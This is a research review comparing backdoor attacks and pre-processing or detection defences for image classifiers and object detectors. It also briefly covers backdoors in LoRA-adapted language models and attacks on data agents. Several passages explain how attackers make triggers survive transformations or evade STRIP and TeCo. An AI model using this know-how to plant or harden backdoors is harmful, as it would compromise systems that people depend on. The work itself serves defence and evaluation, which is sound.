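An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. For backdoors that make the box disappear, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered objects that the detector misses. The base rate, which is the share a clean detector misses, can be very high. Wu and colleagues found that a clean detector missed 79.7 percent of bottles rotated by 90 degrees. With 1 percent poisoning, the detector missed 94.9 percent, so the backdoor added only about 15 percentage points.

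*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used a picture of a face as the trigger, pasted onto people in photographs and scaled to each person's size. One detector was trained on these pictures, and a strengthened one was trained on triggers with added noise computed to make them hard to recognise. The table shows the ASR after digital changes.

| Digital change | Ordinary backdoor | Strengthened backdoor |
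|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| Motion blur, strength 20 | 76.3% | 81.5% |
| Motion blur, strength 50 | 21.2% | 34.1% |
| Heaviest rain | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| "Light": colour saturation × 0.8 | 55.4% | 67.8% |
| "Light": colour saturation × 0.2 | 25.4% | 45.1% |
| "Light": colour saturation × 1.2 | 16.0% | 38.0% |

Rain does little damage, and motion blur does little until it becomes severe. The light test is crude because it uses saturation, which is the strength of the colours rather than the amount of light.

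Qian and colleagues put the trigger on a T-shirt in a simulated 3D scene. The strengthened backdoor's ASR fell from 100 percent at 2 metres to 79 percent at 12 metres. Turning the person reduced it more, to 75 percent at 30 degrees and 29 percent at 60 degrees. They then filmed a person in a real T-shirt. Across nine videos, the ASR ranged from 36 to 78 percent and averaged 60 percent, about 20 points below the result for unaltered digital triggers. A detector without the backdoor missed the person in at most 5 percent of cases. The digital tests predicted the results in rain well, with an ASR of 61 to 78 percent in the rainy videos and 36 to 63 percent in the sunny outdoor ones.

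When the training images show the real trigger object, the backdoor doesn't have to carry over from a digital trigger to a physical one. In *Dangerous Cloaking*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on video frames of people in a T-shirt bought online. The ASR was at or near 100 percent in most of their 19 test videos. Distance and lighting mattered most, because they determine how clearly the camera captures the shirt's logo. The videos contain about 11,800 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

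*CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial interaction between objects as its trigger instead of a pattern. Its ASR was close to 100 percent in four videos with varied lighting, angles and distances, and about 5 percent lower in two with more extreme angles and longer distances. The drop may have been small because an arrangement of objects has no fine detail for distance or blur to erase.

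## Can a defender rely on pre-processing to disable a backdoor?

Pre-processing is unsafe as the only defence against a backdoor, though it is useful as one layer. It can disable a small static patch with almost no downside, but it often fails against other triggers, and an attacker who expects it can prepare for it.

### Why defenders like it

Flipping and ShrinkPad require little from the defender. Li and colleagues point out that most other defences need clean pictures or change the model's parameters. Flipping does neither, and the defender doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. Even someone who uses another company's model over the internet, and can only send it pictures, can therefore use a flip.

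Pre-processing also takes almost no computing time. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons suspected of carrying the backdoor, took about 400 seconds on VGG-19. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, took about 30,000 seconds. Against the BadNets patch, these two defences did no better in practice than a flip or ShrinkPad-4, and all four left an ASR between 0.6 and 1.6 percent. When the trigger was a universal adversarial perturbation, Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 100 percent, while ShrinkPad-4 cut it to 12.4 percent.

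### How DeepSweep chooses its transformations

In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched for good transformations instead of picking one by hand, and combined them with repairs to the model. They built the three attacks used in the search themselves, so they had triggered pictures to test on. One trigger was a watermark across photographs from PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces. The other two were adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10. "L0" changes a few pixels in the corner, and "L2" makes a faint change of limited overall size.

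The search had three steps:

1. Qiu and colleagues applied each of 71 functions, including flips, crops, noise and compression, to 200 clean and 200 triggered pictures per attack. They kept only functions that left accuracy above 70 percent on all three models, then took the six with the lowest average ASR.
2. They chained the six functions together, applied the chain to 10,000 clean pictures and trained the suspect model on the results for five more rounds.
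3. They tried every combination of the six functions on triggered pictures, using the retrained model, and chose the combination with the lowest average ASR for use at test time.

The chosen combination starts with two median filters, which replace each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. One lightens the picture before filtering, and the other shrinks it to 80 percent and enlarges it again afterwards. A third function then shifts the picture by up to 16 percent of its size, rotates it by up to 4 degrees and rescales it by up to 16 percent, all at random.

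The first step produced a discouraging result for anyone hoping to use a single transformation. The best of the 71 functions still left an average ASR of about 59 percent. (The ranking isn't entirely reliable. In a later comparison, a plain flip averaged 77.5 percent on the same attacks and kept accuracy at 89 percent or more, which should have put it in the top six.)

### What DeepSweep achieved

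Qiu and colleagues then added five attacks that the search hadn't used. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model label each picture as the next class in the list, instead of always choosing one target class. The table shows the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Trigger and data | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad-4 | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 98.5% (90.0%) | 18.0% (81.0%) | 73.5% (85.5%) | 96.5% (90.0%) |
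| L0, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% (89.5%) | 8.0% (82.5%) | 98.5% (85.0%) | 97.5% (89.0%) |
| Watermark, PubFig | 100% (96.0%) | 1.0% (91.0%) | 99.5% (96.0%) | 38.5% (93.0%) |
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 100% (83.0%) | 4.5% (78.5%) | 100% (72.0%) | 88.0% (83.0%) |
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 100% (88.0%) | 4.0% (78.0%) | 7.5% (80.0%) | 9.0% (77.5%) |
| Coloured square, PubFig | 100% (95.5%) | 1.5% (87.0%) | 1.5% (94.0%) | 1.5% (91.5%) |
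| BadNets, GTSRB | 98.5% (96.0%) | 3.5% (90.5%) | 8.0% (94.5%) | 0.5% (53.5%) |
| BadNets all-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 67.0% (87.5%) | 3.0% (67.0%) | 13.0% (62.5%) | 2.0% (85.5%) |

ShrinkPad-4 works well against the four square patches but leaves an ASR of at least 73.5 percent for the other four triggers. DeepSweep works against all eight. Qiu and colleagues report that it cut the average ASR from 95.4 to 5.3 percent and average accuracy from 90.7 to 83.1 percent. The two simple operations lowered accuracy by about as much.

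Each figure comes from only 200 pictures, so an accuracy near 80 percent could be off by 5 or 6 points in either direction. The average also uses an accuracy of 76.5 percent for DeepSweep against the all-to-all attack. The paper gives this figure in its comparison with other defences, but elsewhere reports it for the chain of all six functions. With the 67.0 percent in the table, the average would be 81.9 percent.

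A further test on the three attacks from the search separates the effects of pre-processing and retraining. Its test-time chain contains all six functions.

| Trigger | No defence | Six functions at test time | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 98.5% (90.0%) | 42.0% (61.0%) | 39.0% (78.5%) | 20.5% (79.0%) |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% (89.5%) | 13.5% (64.5%) | 11.0% (80.0%) | 8.0% (80.5%) |
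| Watermark, PubFig | 100% (96.0%) | 36.0% (40.0%) | 0% (90.0%) | 1.0% (84.0%) |

Retraining alone does better than pre-processing alone on both measures in every row, but it isn't enough. With retraining only, the coloured square on PubFig still had an ASR of 100 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the full method.

DeepSweep therefore lacks much of the appeal of pre-processing, because the defender needs the model's parameters and 10,000 clean pictures. PubFig's whole training set has only 11,070 pictures, so a defender with 10,000 clean ones could probably train a new model.

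DeepSweep was much less effective when Jiang and colleagues applied it to nine CIFAR-10 triggers, leaving an average ASR of 54.5 percent. The ASR for the L2 trigger did fall to 15.7 percent, close to the original result. Their version lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, which suggests it distorted the pictures less than the original did. They also added triggers, such as reflections and colour filters, that differ from anything in the original search.

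### The price in clean accuracy

Almost all the images a deployed model receives are clean, so a transformation that lowers accuracy on clean images does so all the time but helps only during an attack. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a flip lowered accuracy by less than one point on all six models, while ShrinkPad-4 lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 points. For the BadNets model on VGG-19, ShrinkPad-4 raised the error rate from 8.1 to 12.4 percent.

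How much accuracy a classifier loses when images are flipped depends on what they show. A mirrored truck still looks like a truck, but a mirrored "turn right" sign looks like "turn left", and mirrored digits on a speed limit sign make no sense. In Qiu and colleagues' test on GTSRB, flipping disabled the trigger but made the classifier useless by cutting its accuracy from 96.0 to 53.5 percent, probably because of signs like these.

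Compression and blurring reduce accuracy more on small pictures. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6 to 13 points across Jiang and colleagues' nine models. The small Gaussian blur in the LADDER experiments lowered the BadNets model's accuracy by about 26 points.

These filters degrade small pictures most because they work on a fixed number of pixels. A 5-by-5 window spans 16 percent of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, enough to merge a cat's ear with the background, but only about 2 percent of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. DeepSweep's first median filter lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and by only 2 on the larger PubFig faces.

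This advantage disappears when the transformation scales with the size of the image. DeepSweep's random shift, rotation and rescaling caused a loss of 5.5 to 9.5 points on CIFAR-10, but 22 points on PubFig. A shift of 16 percent can push part of a face out of the frame at any resolution.

A model loses less accuracy on distorted pictures if it has trained on pictures with the same distortion. In the table above, five rounds of retraining raised accuracy under the six-function chain from 40 to 84 percent on PubFig and recovered 16 to 18 points on CIFAR-10.

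However, the retraining pictures must be clean, or the model may learn to recognise the distorted trigger as well, as happened with FTrojan.

### Attackers who prepare

The main objection to this defence is that the attacker can deliberately use the same pre-processing, as Li and colleagues did to strengthen their attacks.

The defender can respond with stronger pre-processing than the attacker trained for. When attacks were trained to withstand shrinking by up to 4 pixels, their ASR stayed high up to that limit and fell sharply beyond it. But the attacker can also train on larger shrinks, and the patch and Blended attacks that did so still had an ASR of about 100 percent under ShrinkPad-4. The label-consistent attack became weaker with this training, because it had too few poisoned pictures to cover so many versions of the trigger. Stronger pre-processing can therefore force the attacker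 to poison more data, but it also lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Qiu and colleagues reply that random transformations make it hard for an attacker to predict what will happen to a trigger. They suggest going further by preparing several test-time chains of transformations and choosing one at random for each picture. The suggestion sounds reasonable, but they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the defence.

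Randomizing the transformations probably helps defenders less than they hope, because an attacker who trains on random versions of the trigger needs to know only the likely range of the transformations, not the exact setting for each picture. Combining different operations seems more promising, because the trigger then has to survive being moved, smoothed and resized together. But these operations hardly affect a trigger such as a uniform tint, so its designer doesn't need to predict the combination.

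When the transformation is random, an attacker can also retry a picture that failed. If a triggered picture activates the backdoor 18 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, at least one of five attempts succeeds 63 percent of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because in practice some pictures will fail every time and others will usually succeed. Repeated attempts matter most for systems that see the same object many times, such as a car filming a road sign.

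Pre-processing can even help the attacker. Abbasi and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks, which hide a trigger that appears only after the software shrinks the picture. A person who checks the full-size original sees nothing wrong.

### Random colour shifts

A defender who suspects a colour trigger could try to cancel it by changing the image's colours again. Jiang and colleagues tried this in 50 runs, shifting each colour component by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, and it worked in only some of them.

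If the trigger's shift is $t$ and the defender's is $r$, the two cancel only if $r$ is close to $-t$. The defender doesn't know $t$, and a random $r$ has the opposite sign in all three components only one time in eight. If $r$ points the same way as $t$, it strengthens the trigger. Such a shift can also make clean pictures look as if they carry the trigger, which may be why accuracy fell in some of the runs where the ASR rose.

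The large differences between runs suggest that each run used one shift for all its pictures. If each picture had received its own random shift, the effects would have averaged out over thousands of pictures, and the 50 results would have been almost identical. Drawing a new shift for each picture would give a defender a steadier ASR but the same average protection.

Varying colours during training wasn't much better. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was still between 81.6 and 96.8 percent across triggers designed in six colour systems.

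### How well researchers test these defences

DeepSweep's evaluation has gaps that are common in this field. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025 and found that only about 58 percent considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. (This is a different work from the 2023 *SoK* on trigger designs.) The omission is especially serious for pre-processing, because an attacker can prepare for a known flip or shrink with only a small change to the poisoned pictures.

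Most of the attacks in these papers are also old and simple. BadNets and Blended are the most common, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. The triggers are usually visible, and the attacker usually changes the labels. Tests like these favour pre-processing, since a flip or ShrinkPad works best against a fixed patch. The defences used for comparison are dated too, so a new method can look strong by beating weak ones.

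More than 73 percent of the papers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, while about 20 percent used the full ImageNet collection. Small pictures exaggerate how much blurring reduces clean accuracy, so the bias can make this defence look either better or worse than it is. Many papers don't report that reduction, as only about 48 percent of those at AI conferences and 39 percent of those at security conferences gave clean accuracy.

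Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which many defences that worked on MNIST failed on larger pictures. On ImageNet, only one method kept accuracy high and ASR low. The experiments used each method's default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to choose better settings, or to decide how far ShrinkPad should shrink a picture.

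Abbasi and colleagues also conclude that attackers can weaken these defences by designing triggers to withstand the transformations in use. They recommend combining transformations with checking the training data and inspecting the model. Transformations can also be used to detect triggered pictures instead of disabling the backdoor. TeCo, one method they describe, applies several common distortions to a picture and measures how the model's answers change, because distortions tend to affect triggered pictures differently from clean ones. The defender needs only the model's labels and no clean data, but the extra checks take time and can flag unusual clean pictures by mistake.

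Adding a repair step to pre-processing doesn't guarantee protection either. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 methods that try to remove a backdoor from the model itself, using eight attacks and 122,236 experiments. Their performance varied considerably, and most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones.

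## Why does surviving pre-processing tell more than unchanged clean accuracy?

Most backdoors pass the clean-accuracy test, which checks whether they are hidden, so it does little to distinguish between attacks. Attacks differ enormously in whether their triggers still work after pre-processing changes the picture, so testing this separates them better. The accuracy test is still needed because the pre-processing test doesn't show whether a backdoor is hidden.

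### What clean accuracy leaves out

Clean accuracy is measured on pictures without a trigger, so it can't prove that a trigger works. Two models could give the same answers on every clean picture but differ on every triggered one. A model that nobody has attacked also has unchanged clean accuracy.

Failed attacks can also leave clean accuracy unchanged. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with ten attacks on four datasets. The table shows some of their results on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colours in a picture, and Adap-Patch is a patch attack designed to make triggered pictures look normal inside the network.

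| Attack | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.7% | – |
| BadNets | 5% | 88.3% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 5% | 88.9% | 73.6% |
| BppAttack | 0.3% | 88.3% | 1.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 88.1% | 0.6% |

All four attacked models have slightly higher clean accuracy than the clean one. But the last two have no working backdoor, since the base rate for a ten-class model with 88 percent accuracy is about 1.3 percent. Abad and colleagues found the same on the full ImageNet. Their DenseNet-121 models had a clean accuracy of 69.6 percent without an attack, 70.5 percent with a BadNets backdoor that worked 80 percent of the time, and 69.7 percent with an adversarial trigger that worked 0.02 percent of the time.

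Tajalli and colleagues warn that a failed backdoor can also look stealthy on other measures, such as how much the trigger changes the activity in the network's last convolutional layer. For BppAttack on Imagenette, this change was 59.2 at the higher poisoning rate and 0.4 at the lower one. The model poisoned at the lower rate seems far harder to catch, but only because its backdoor failed.

### Why almost every attack passes

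A poisoning rate of 5 percent leaves 95 percent of the training set unaltered, which is plenty for learning the ordinary task. What the model learns about the trigger rarely affects its predictions on images without the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues trained 19 backdoored models on CIFAR-10. The models' clean accuracies were between 93.4 and 95.0 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for a clean model, but their attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 30.1 to 100 percent.

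A user also has no clean copy of the model to compare with. Three research groups trained clean versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reported accuracies of 90.1, 93.1 and 94.7 percent. This gap of almost 5 points comes only from differences in training and would easily hide the 1 or 2 points of accuracy lost to a typical backdoor.

The accuracy test does catch some attacks. In Tajalli and colleagues' experiments, WaNet lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, from 73.3 to less than 67 percent. The loss was about the same at poisoning rates of 5 and 0.3 percent, so the number of poisoned pictures probably wasn't the cause. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the Blended attack cut VGG-19's average accuracy from 72.4 to 54.4 percent, but that average covers poisoning rates up to 20 percent, far more than a careful attacker would use.

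Clean accuracy is most useful for detecting clean-image backdoors, where the attacker can change labels but not pictures. The trigger must therefore be something that already occurs in the data, such as a certain background colour. Ordinary test pictures can contain it too, so the model may misclassify them. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that an earlier attack, FLIP, often lowers clean accuracy by more than 8 points when it reaches an attack success rate above 50 percent.

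But better attacks remove this advantage. Xu and colleagues used an image generator to find natural features that are easy to learn and have little to do with the class. Their attack reached an ASR of 97.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point. It also kept an ASR of at least 98 percent after compression, colour changes and geometric distortion, so it passes both the clean-accuracy and pre-processing tests.

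Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. In the same paper, an older attack on models that give each picture several labels reduced the average score across all classes by about 2 percent, but reduced the score for the class it relabelled by about 20 percent. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on removing backdoors, where good overall accuracy can hide losses in particular classes. Reporting accuracy for each class would make the test more sensitive with almost no extra work.

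### What pre-processing adds

Training a backdoored model amounts to finding parameters $w$ that achieve

$$\min_{w}\;\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_w(x),\,y\bigr)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_w(S(x)),\,t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term trains the model to label clean pictures correctly, which clean accuracy measures. The second trains it to give triggered pictures the target label, which ordinary ASR measures. Training improves both measures directly, so it isn't surprising that most attacks do well on them.

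Pre-processing replaces $S(x)$ with $T(S(x))$, which appears in neither term. The result therefore depends on whether the model still responds to the trigger in versions it was not trained on. Researchers test classifiers on new pictures for the same reason. The advantage shrinks if the poisoned training pictures went through the same transformation, because the model was then trained on transformed triggers.

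In the LADDER experiments, Liu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 in eleven ways, which allows a direct comparison of the two tests. All eleven attacks had an ASR of at least 97 percent on unprocessed pictures. The table orders them by how many percentage points they lowered clean accuracy from the clean model's 93.1 percent. The last column averages each attack's ASR over the eight blurring, filtering, brightness and compression tests described earlier, which did not include three of the attacks.

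| Attack | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Average ASR after pre-processing |
|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 0.32 | 90.2% |
| FTrojan | 0.61 | 24.2% |
| WaNet | 0.83 | – |
| Narcissus-D | 0.97 | 42.9% |
| SIG | 1.00 | – |
| BadNets | 1.09 | 73.3% |
| DUBA | 1.17 | 46.3% |
| BELT | 1.56 | 42.7% |
| HCB | 1.97 | 73.6% |
| FIBA | 2.01 | 72.7% |
| Refool | 2.05 | – |

(The paper prints 32.6 percent for FTrojan, because that average includes the unprocessed pictures. The averages for the other seven attacks don't.)

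The accuracy losses all lie within 2.1 points, while the average ASRs range from 24 to 90 percent. FTrojan has the second-smallest accuracy loss but the lowest survival. Someone comparing LADDER and FTrojan by clean accuracy would consider them nearly equal.

With 10,000 test pictures, an accuracy of 93 percent is uncertain by about half a point, so the difference between losses of 0.32 and 0.61 could be chance. The two attacks' ASRs differ by 66 points, and an ASR measured on 9,000 pictures is uncertain by at most about 1 point. Repeating the training would add some variation to both measures, but hardly enough to explain a 66-point gap.

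Clean accuracy doesn't predict survival here either. Across the eight attacks with both figures, the rank correlation between a small accuracy loss and a high average ASR is −0.05, practically zero. Without LADDER, it is −0.57, so attacks that reduced accuracy more tended to survive better. Seven attacks are too few to conclude much from, but these results don't support the idea that a well-hidden backdoor is also robust.

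One could object that Liu and colleagues designed LADDER to survive operations like these, and that none of the eight moves the trigger. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues helps with both points, because it comes from another group and includes ShrinkPad. The model with the faint L2 trigger had a clean accuracy of 90.2 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for a clean model. Its ASR fell from 99.9 percent to between 9 and 16 percent under DeepSweep, ShrinkPad and compression. Refool cost 1.4 points of accuracy but kept an average ASR of 75 percent under the same three defences. (The paper prints 79 percent for Refool, because its averages include the undefended result.)

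### Is it a stronger test?

An attack can survive pre-processing and still lower clean accuracy. For example, a model that labels every picture "deer" has an ASR of 100 percent after any flip, crop or blur, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10 percent, so any user would reject it.

FIBA kept an ASR of about 94 percent under both Gaussian blurs, almost as high as LADDER's, but caused the second-largest accuracy loss of the eleven attacks. On GTSRB, it lost 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 for LADDER.

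An attacker can also raise the attack success rate (ASR) by accepting lower clean accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained models on images poisoned with their colour shift, at four poisoning rates. The table shows the ASR without pre-processing, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (90.1%) | – (66.9%) | – (93.3%) | – (71.7%) |
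| 3% | 93.8% (89.9%) | 93.3% (66.5%) | 95.0% (93.2%) | 96.4% (70.3%) |
| 5% | 97.6% (89.8%) | 96.3% (65.9%) | 99.7% (93.4%) | 98.2% (69.1%) |
| 8% | 98.5% (89.5%) | 98.5% (65.8%) | 99.4% (91.6%) | 99.0% (68.8%) |
| 10% | 99.0% (87.6%) | 98.8% (64.0%) | 99.9% (87.6%) | 99.2% (66.5%) |

Apart from small reversals on GTSRB, more poisoning raises the ASR and lowers clean accuracy. On all four datasets, going from 8 to 10 percent poisoning adds at most 0.6 points of ASR but lowers accuracy by at least 1.7 points. On GTSRB, going from 3 to 5 percent adds almost 5 points of ASR without lowering accuracy, while going from 5 to 10 percent adds only 0.2 points and lowers accuracy by almost 6. Jiang and colleagues chose 5 percent because of this tradeoff.

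The table doesn't include pre-processing, so it can't show whether heavier poisoning would also make the tint more robust. It does show why an ASR means little without the clean accuracy. If one paper poisons 10 percent of the data and another poisons 3 percent, the first attack may do better after a crop partly because heavier poisoning raised its ASR and lowered its clean accuracy.

Among attacks that have already passed the accuracy test, pre-processing therefore reveals large differences that clean accuracy can't. The accuracy test still has to come first, to exclude models that nobody would accept. Abad and colleagues found that many papers on defences leave out clean accuracy, so readers of those papers can't apply both tests.

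This comparison is also useful only to people who know the trigger. Users who receive a suspicious model can measure its clean accuracy in minutes but have no triggered pictures to blur or crop, so clean accuracy may be the only one of the two measures they can use, even if they learn little from it.

### Can robustness give an attack away?

Another objection is that a trigger can be detected because it survives changes to the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to detect backdoors. It blends the incoming picture with many randomly chosen clean ones and compares the model's predictions for the blends. If the incoming picture is clean, the predictions should vary, because each blend contains different objects. If they stay the same, something in the incoming picture is probably overriding everything else.

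Gao and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits, using a small square that made the model classify images as 7. When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the predictions varied widely. When they blended the same 8 with the square added, the model predicted 7 every time. They argue that the attack's strength therefore helps the defender detect it. On three datasets, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of clean pictures, it missed fewer than 1 percent of triggered ones overall.

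The objection is right for triggers that survive blending, but a trigger can survive blur or compression without surviving that. Jiang and colleagues report that STRIP couldn't distinguish pictures with their colour shift from clean ones, and Liu and colleagues report the same for LADDER. Both explain that the added pictures destroy the trigger. For the colour shift, this is easy to see. If $p$ is a pixel of the original picture, $t$ the tint and $q$ a pixel of the added picture, an equal blend gives

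$$\tfrac12(p+t)+\tfrac12\,q \;=\; \tfrac12(p+q)+\tfrac12\,t.$$

Mixing in another picture halves the tint, and that picture's colours can easily outweigh the tint that remains. Blurring leaves the tint at full strength.

A trigger that survives some operations but not others can also be detected. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a detector called TeCo, which applies 15 kinds of distortion to a picture at five strengths. For each kind, TeCo records the lowest strength that changes the model's label, or 6 if none does. It flags the picture if the standard deviation of these numbers is high. With four kinds of distortion, a clean picture might give 3, 3, 4 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A triggered picture might give 1, 6, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

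*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) applies a related idea to object detectors. Its method flags an image if the detections change unusually little when the background changes and unusually much when the objects change.

Being easy to detect is a drawback for an attacker, but fragile triggers have it too. FTrojan keeps about 75 percent of its success after a change of brightness and 11 percent or less after blurring, filtering or compression. TeCo is designed to detect this kind of uneven response. A trigger that survived every distortion would score 0 and escape TeCo, although STRIP might catch it more easily.

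## What attack success rate is high enough to call an attack robust?

Researchers haven't agreed on what success rate makes an attack robust. Nobody appears to have derived a cut-off of 70 percent after pre-processing or proposed it as a standard, though it sounds reasonable. Papers that mention the number report it as a measured result.

### Results near 70 percent

In *BadSR*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) attacked super-resolution models, which turn small pictures into larger, sharper ones. When the small picture contains the trigger, the backdoored model's output takes on features of an image the attacker chose. They tested a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels in the pictures. The attack kept an ASR of at least 70 percent on all five models, and they concluded that the defence is not effective.

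That conclusion would be the same with a threshold of 65 or 75 percent instead of 70. Without the defence, the ASR on the same set of pictures was between 80.9 and 88.3 percent, so no model lost more than about 18 points. Guo and colleagues reduced the brightness levels before training and the models learned from the processed pictures, so the experiment also isn't a test of pre-processing in the usual sense. A separate classifier with 92.4 percent accuracy labelled each output as a success or failure.

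The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also uses a figure of about 70 percent. It describes a backdoor as "successfully injected" into a fake-face detector at that ASR, after the attacker poisoned 3 percent of the data. Here "successfully" means only that the model learned the backdoor, not that the backdoor survived any image transformations.

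The DeepSweep search did use an explicit cut-off of 70 percent, but for clean accuracy, not for ASR.

Many authors give no minimum success rate for robustness. Li and colleagues set none for transformations, and Jiang and colleagues require only that a robust attack is "still effective" after pre-processing. Chen and colleagues asked for a "high" success rate but defined success strictly. Because face recognition systems often return no name when confidence is low, they counted a face as a match only if the model gave it a probability above 85 percent. Most later papers count the model's top answer whatever its probability. An attack with an ASR of 70 percent under the strict rule would therefore score at least 70 percent under the usual one, and probably more.

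Abad and colleagues' *SoK* lists the lack of standard terms and consistent reporting among the open problems in research on backdoor defences.

### Cut-offs that authors do state

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call a defence successful only if it brings the ASR below 20 percent. They also say a working attack should have an ASR above some threshold $\tau$, but they don't give a value for $\tau$.

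If an attack counts as successful at an attack success rate (ASR) of 70 percent or more, and a defence counts as successful when the ASR is below 20 percent, then neither succeeds in between. Qi and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which remove poisoned pictures or repair the model, against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. Of the 132 combinations, 78 ended with an ASR below 20 percent, 38 with 70 percent or more, and 16 in between.

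Each of these figures is an average over three training runs, and some of the 16 are in the middle only because of the averaging. Against the defence SentiNet, an attack called ISSBA had an average ASR of 34.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 55.7 points. Three percentages can have that average and spread only if two are close to 0 and one is close to 100, such as 2.5, 2.5 and 99. SentiNet evidently stopped the attack almost completely in two runs and failed in the third, so no run had an ASR near 35 percent.

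Other attacks fall between the two cut-offs even without a defence. On GTSRB, SIG had an undefended ASR of 52.9 percent, and Adap-Patch had 53.4 percent. Qi and colleagues say they chose the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high ASR, so they apparently count about 53 percent as high. Under a 70 percent rule, both attacks would count as failures before any defence was applied.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), on language models, uses three levels of attack success instead of one. With 15 poisoned training examples, the attack succeeds more often than chance would explain. With 19, it succeeds about half the time. With 23, it succeeds more than 90 percent of the time and its success rate varies little between training runs, so the paper calls it "reliable". Since the success rate rises from about 50 to over 90 percent between 19 and 23 examples, lowering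 the cut-off from 90 to 70 percent would mean this attacker needs at most four fewer examples.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), which covers attacks on language models that analyse data for users, bases its cut-offs for success on an attack's consequences. An attack meant to exhaust the system's resources succeeds if one request uses more than five times as much as a normal one. An attack meant to mislead succeeds if the reported figure is within 10 percent of the attack's target, because a figure that close can change a decision. The paper also varies both cut-offs to see how much its results depend on them. These cut-offs determine whether a single attempt succeeded, so they don't establish what share of attempts must succeed for an attack to count as robust.

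A closer parallel is *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), which studies patterns that fool models nobody has tampered with. It sets a success threshold of 60 percent for transformed patterns, then repeats the comparison at 50 and 70 percent. The new method performed best at all three thresholds, so that result didn't depend on the choice of 60.

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Hou and colleagues, the Input-Aware attack kept a success rate between 70.6 and 81.7 percent under five transformations: flipping, rotation, shrinking with padding, cropping with resizing, and blurring. It passes all five tests at a cut-off of 70 percent but not at 75. JPEG compression cut its success rate to less than 2 percent, so for this attack, including compression matters far more than moving the cut-off by 5 points.

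### How the average decides the verdict

An attack tested under several operations has several success rates, and authors often combine them into one number. Jiang and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10 under DeepSweep, ShrinkPad by 2 pixels and JPEG compression at quality 75. Their published average also includes the success rate without any defence. The table compares that average with two other ways to summarise the same measurements.

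| Attack | Published average | Average of the three defences | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 93.9% | 92.7% | 87.6% |
| Refool | 79.2% | 74.8% | 44.6% |
| Filter | 75.1% | 67.1% | 23.2% |
| BadNets | 67.8% | 57.1% | 41.6% |
| Input-Aware | 55.8% | 41.5% | 32.7% |
| WaNet | 53.0% | 38.6% | 13.1% |
| Blended | 45.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| L0 | 44.0% | 32.8% | 19.9% |
| L2 | 34.3% | 12.4% | 9.2% |

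At a cut-off of 70 percent, three attacks count as robust if judged by the published average, two by the average across the defences, and one by the lowest value.

Including the undefended result always helps an attack that the defences weaken. If $u$ is the ASR without a defence and $\bar r$ is the average over $n$ defences, the published figure is

$$\frac{u + n\,\bar r}{n+1}.$$

If the average includes an undefended ASR of 100 percent, an attack tested against three defences needs to average only 60 percent under them to reach 70 percent overall. An attack that all three defences stopped completely would still score 25 percent.

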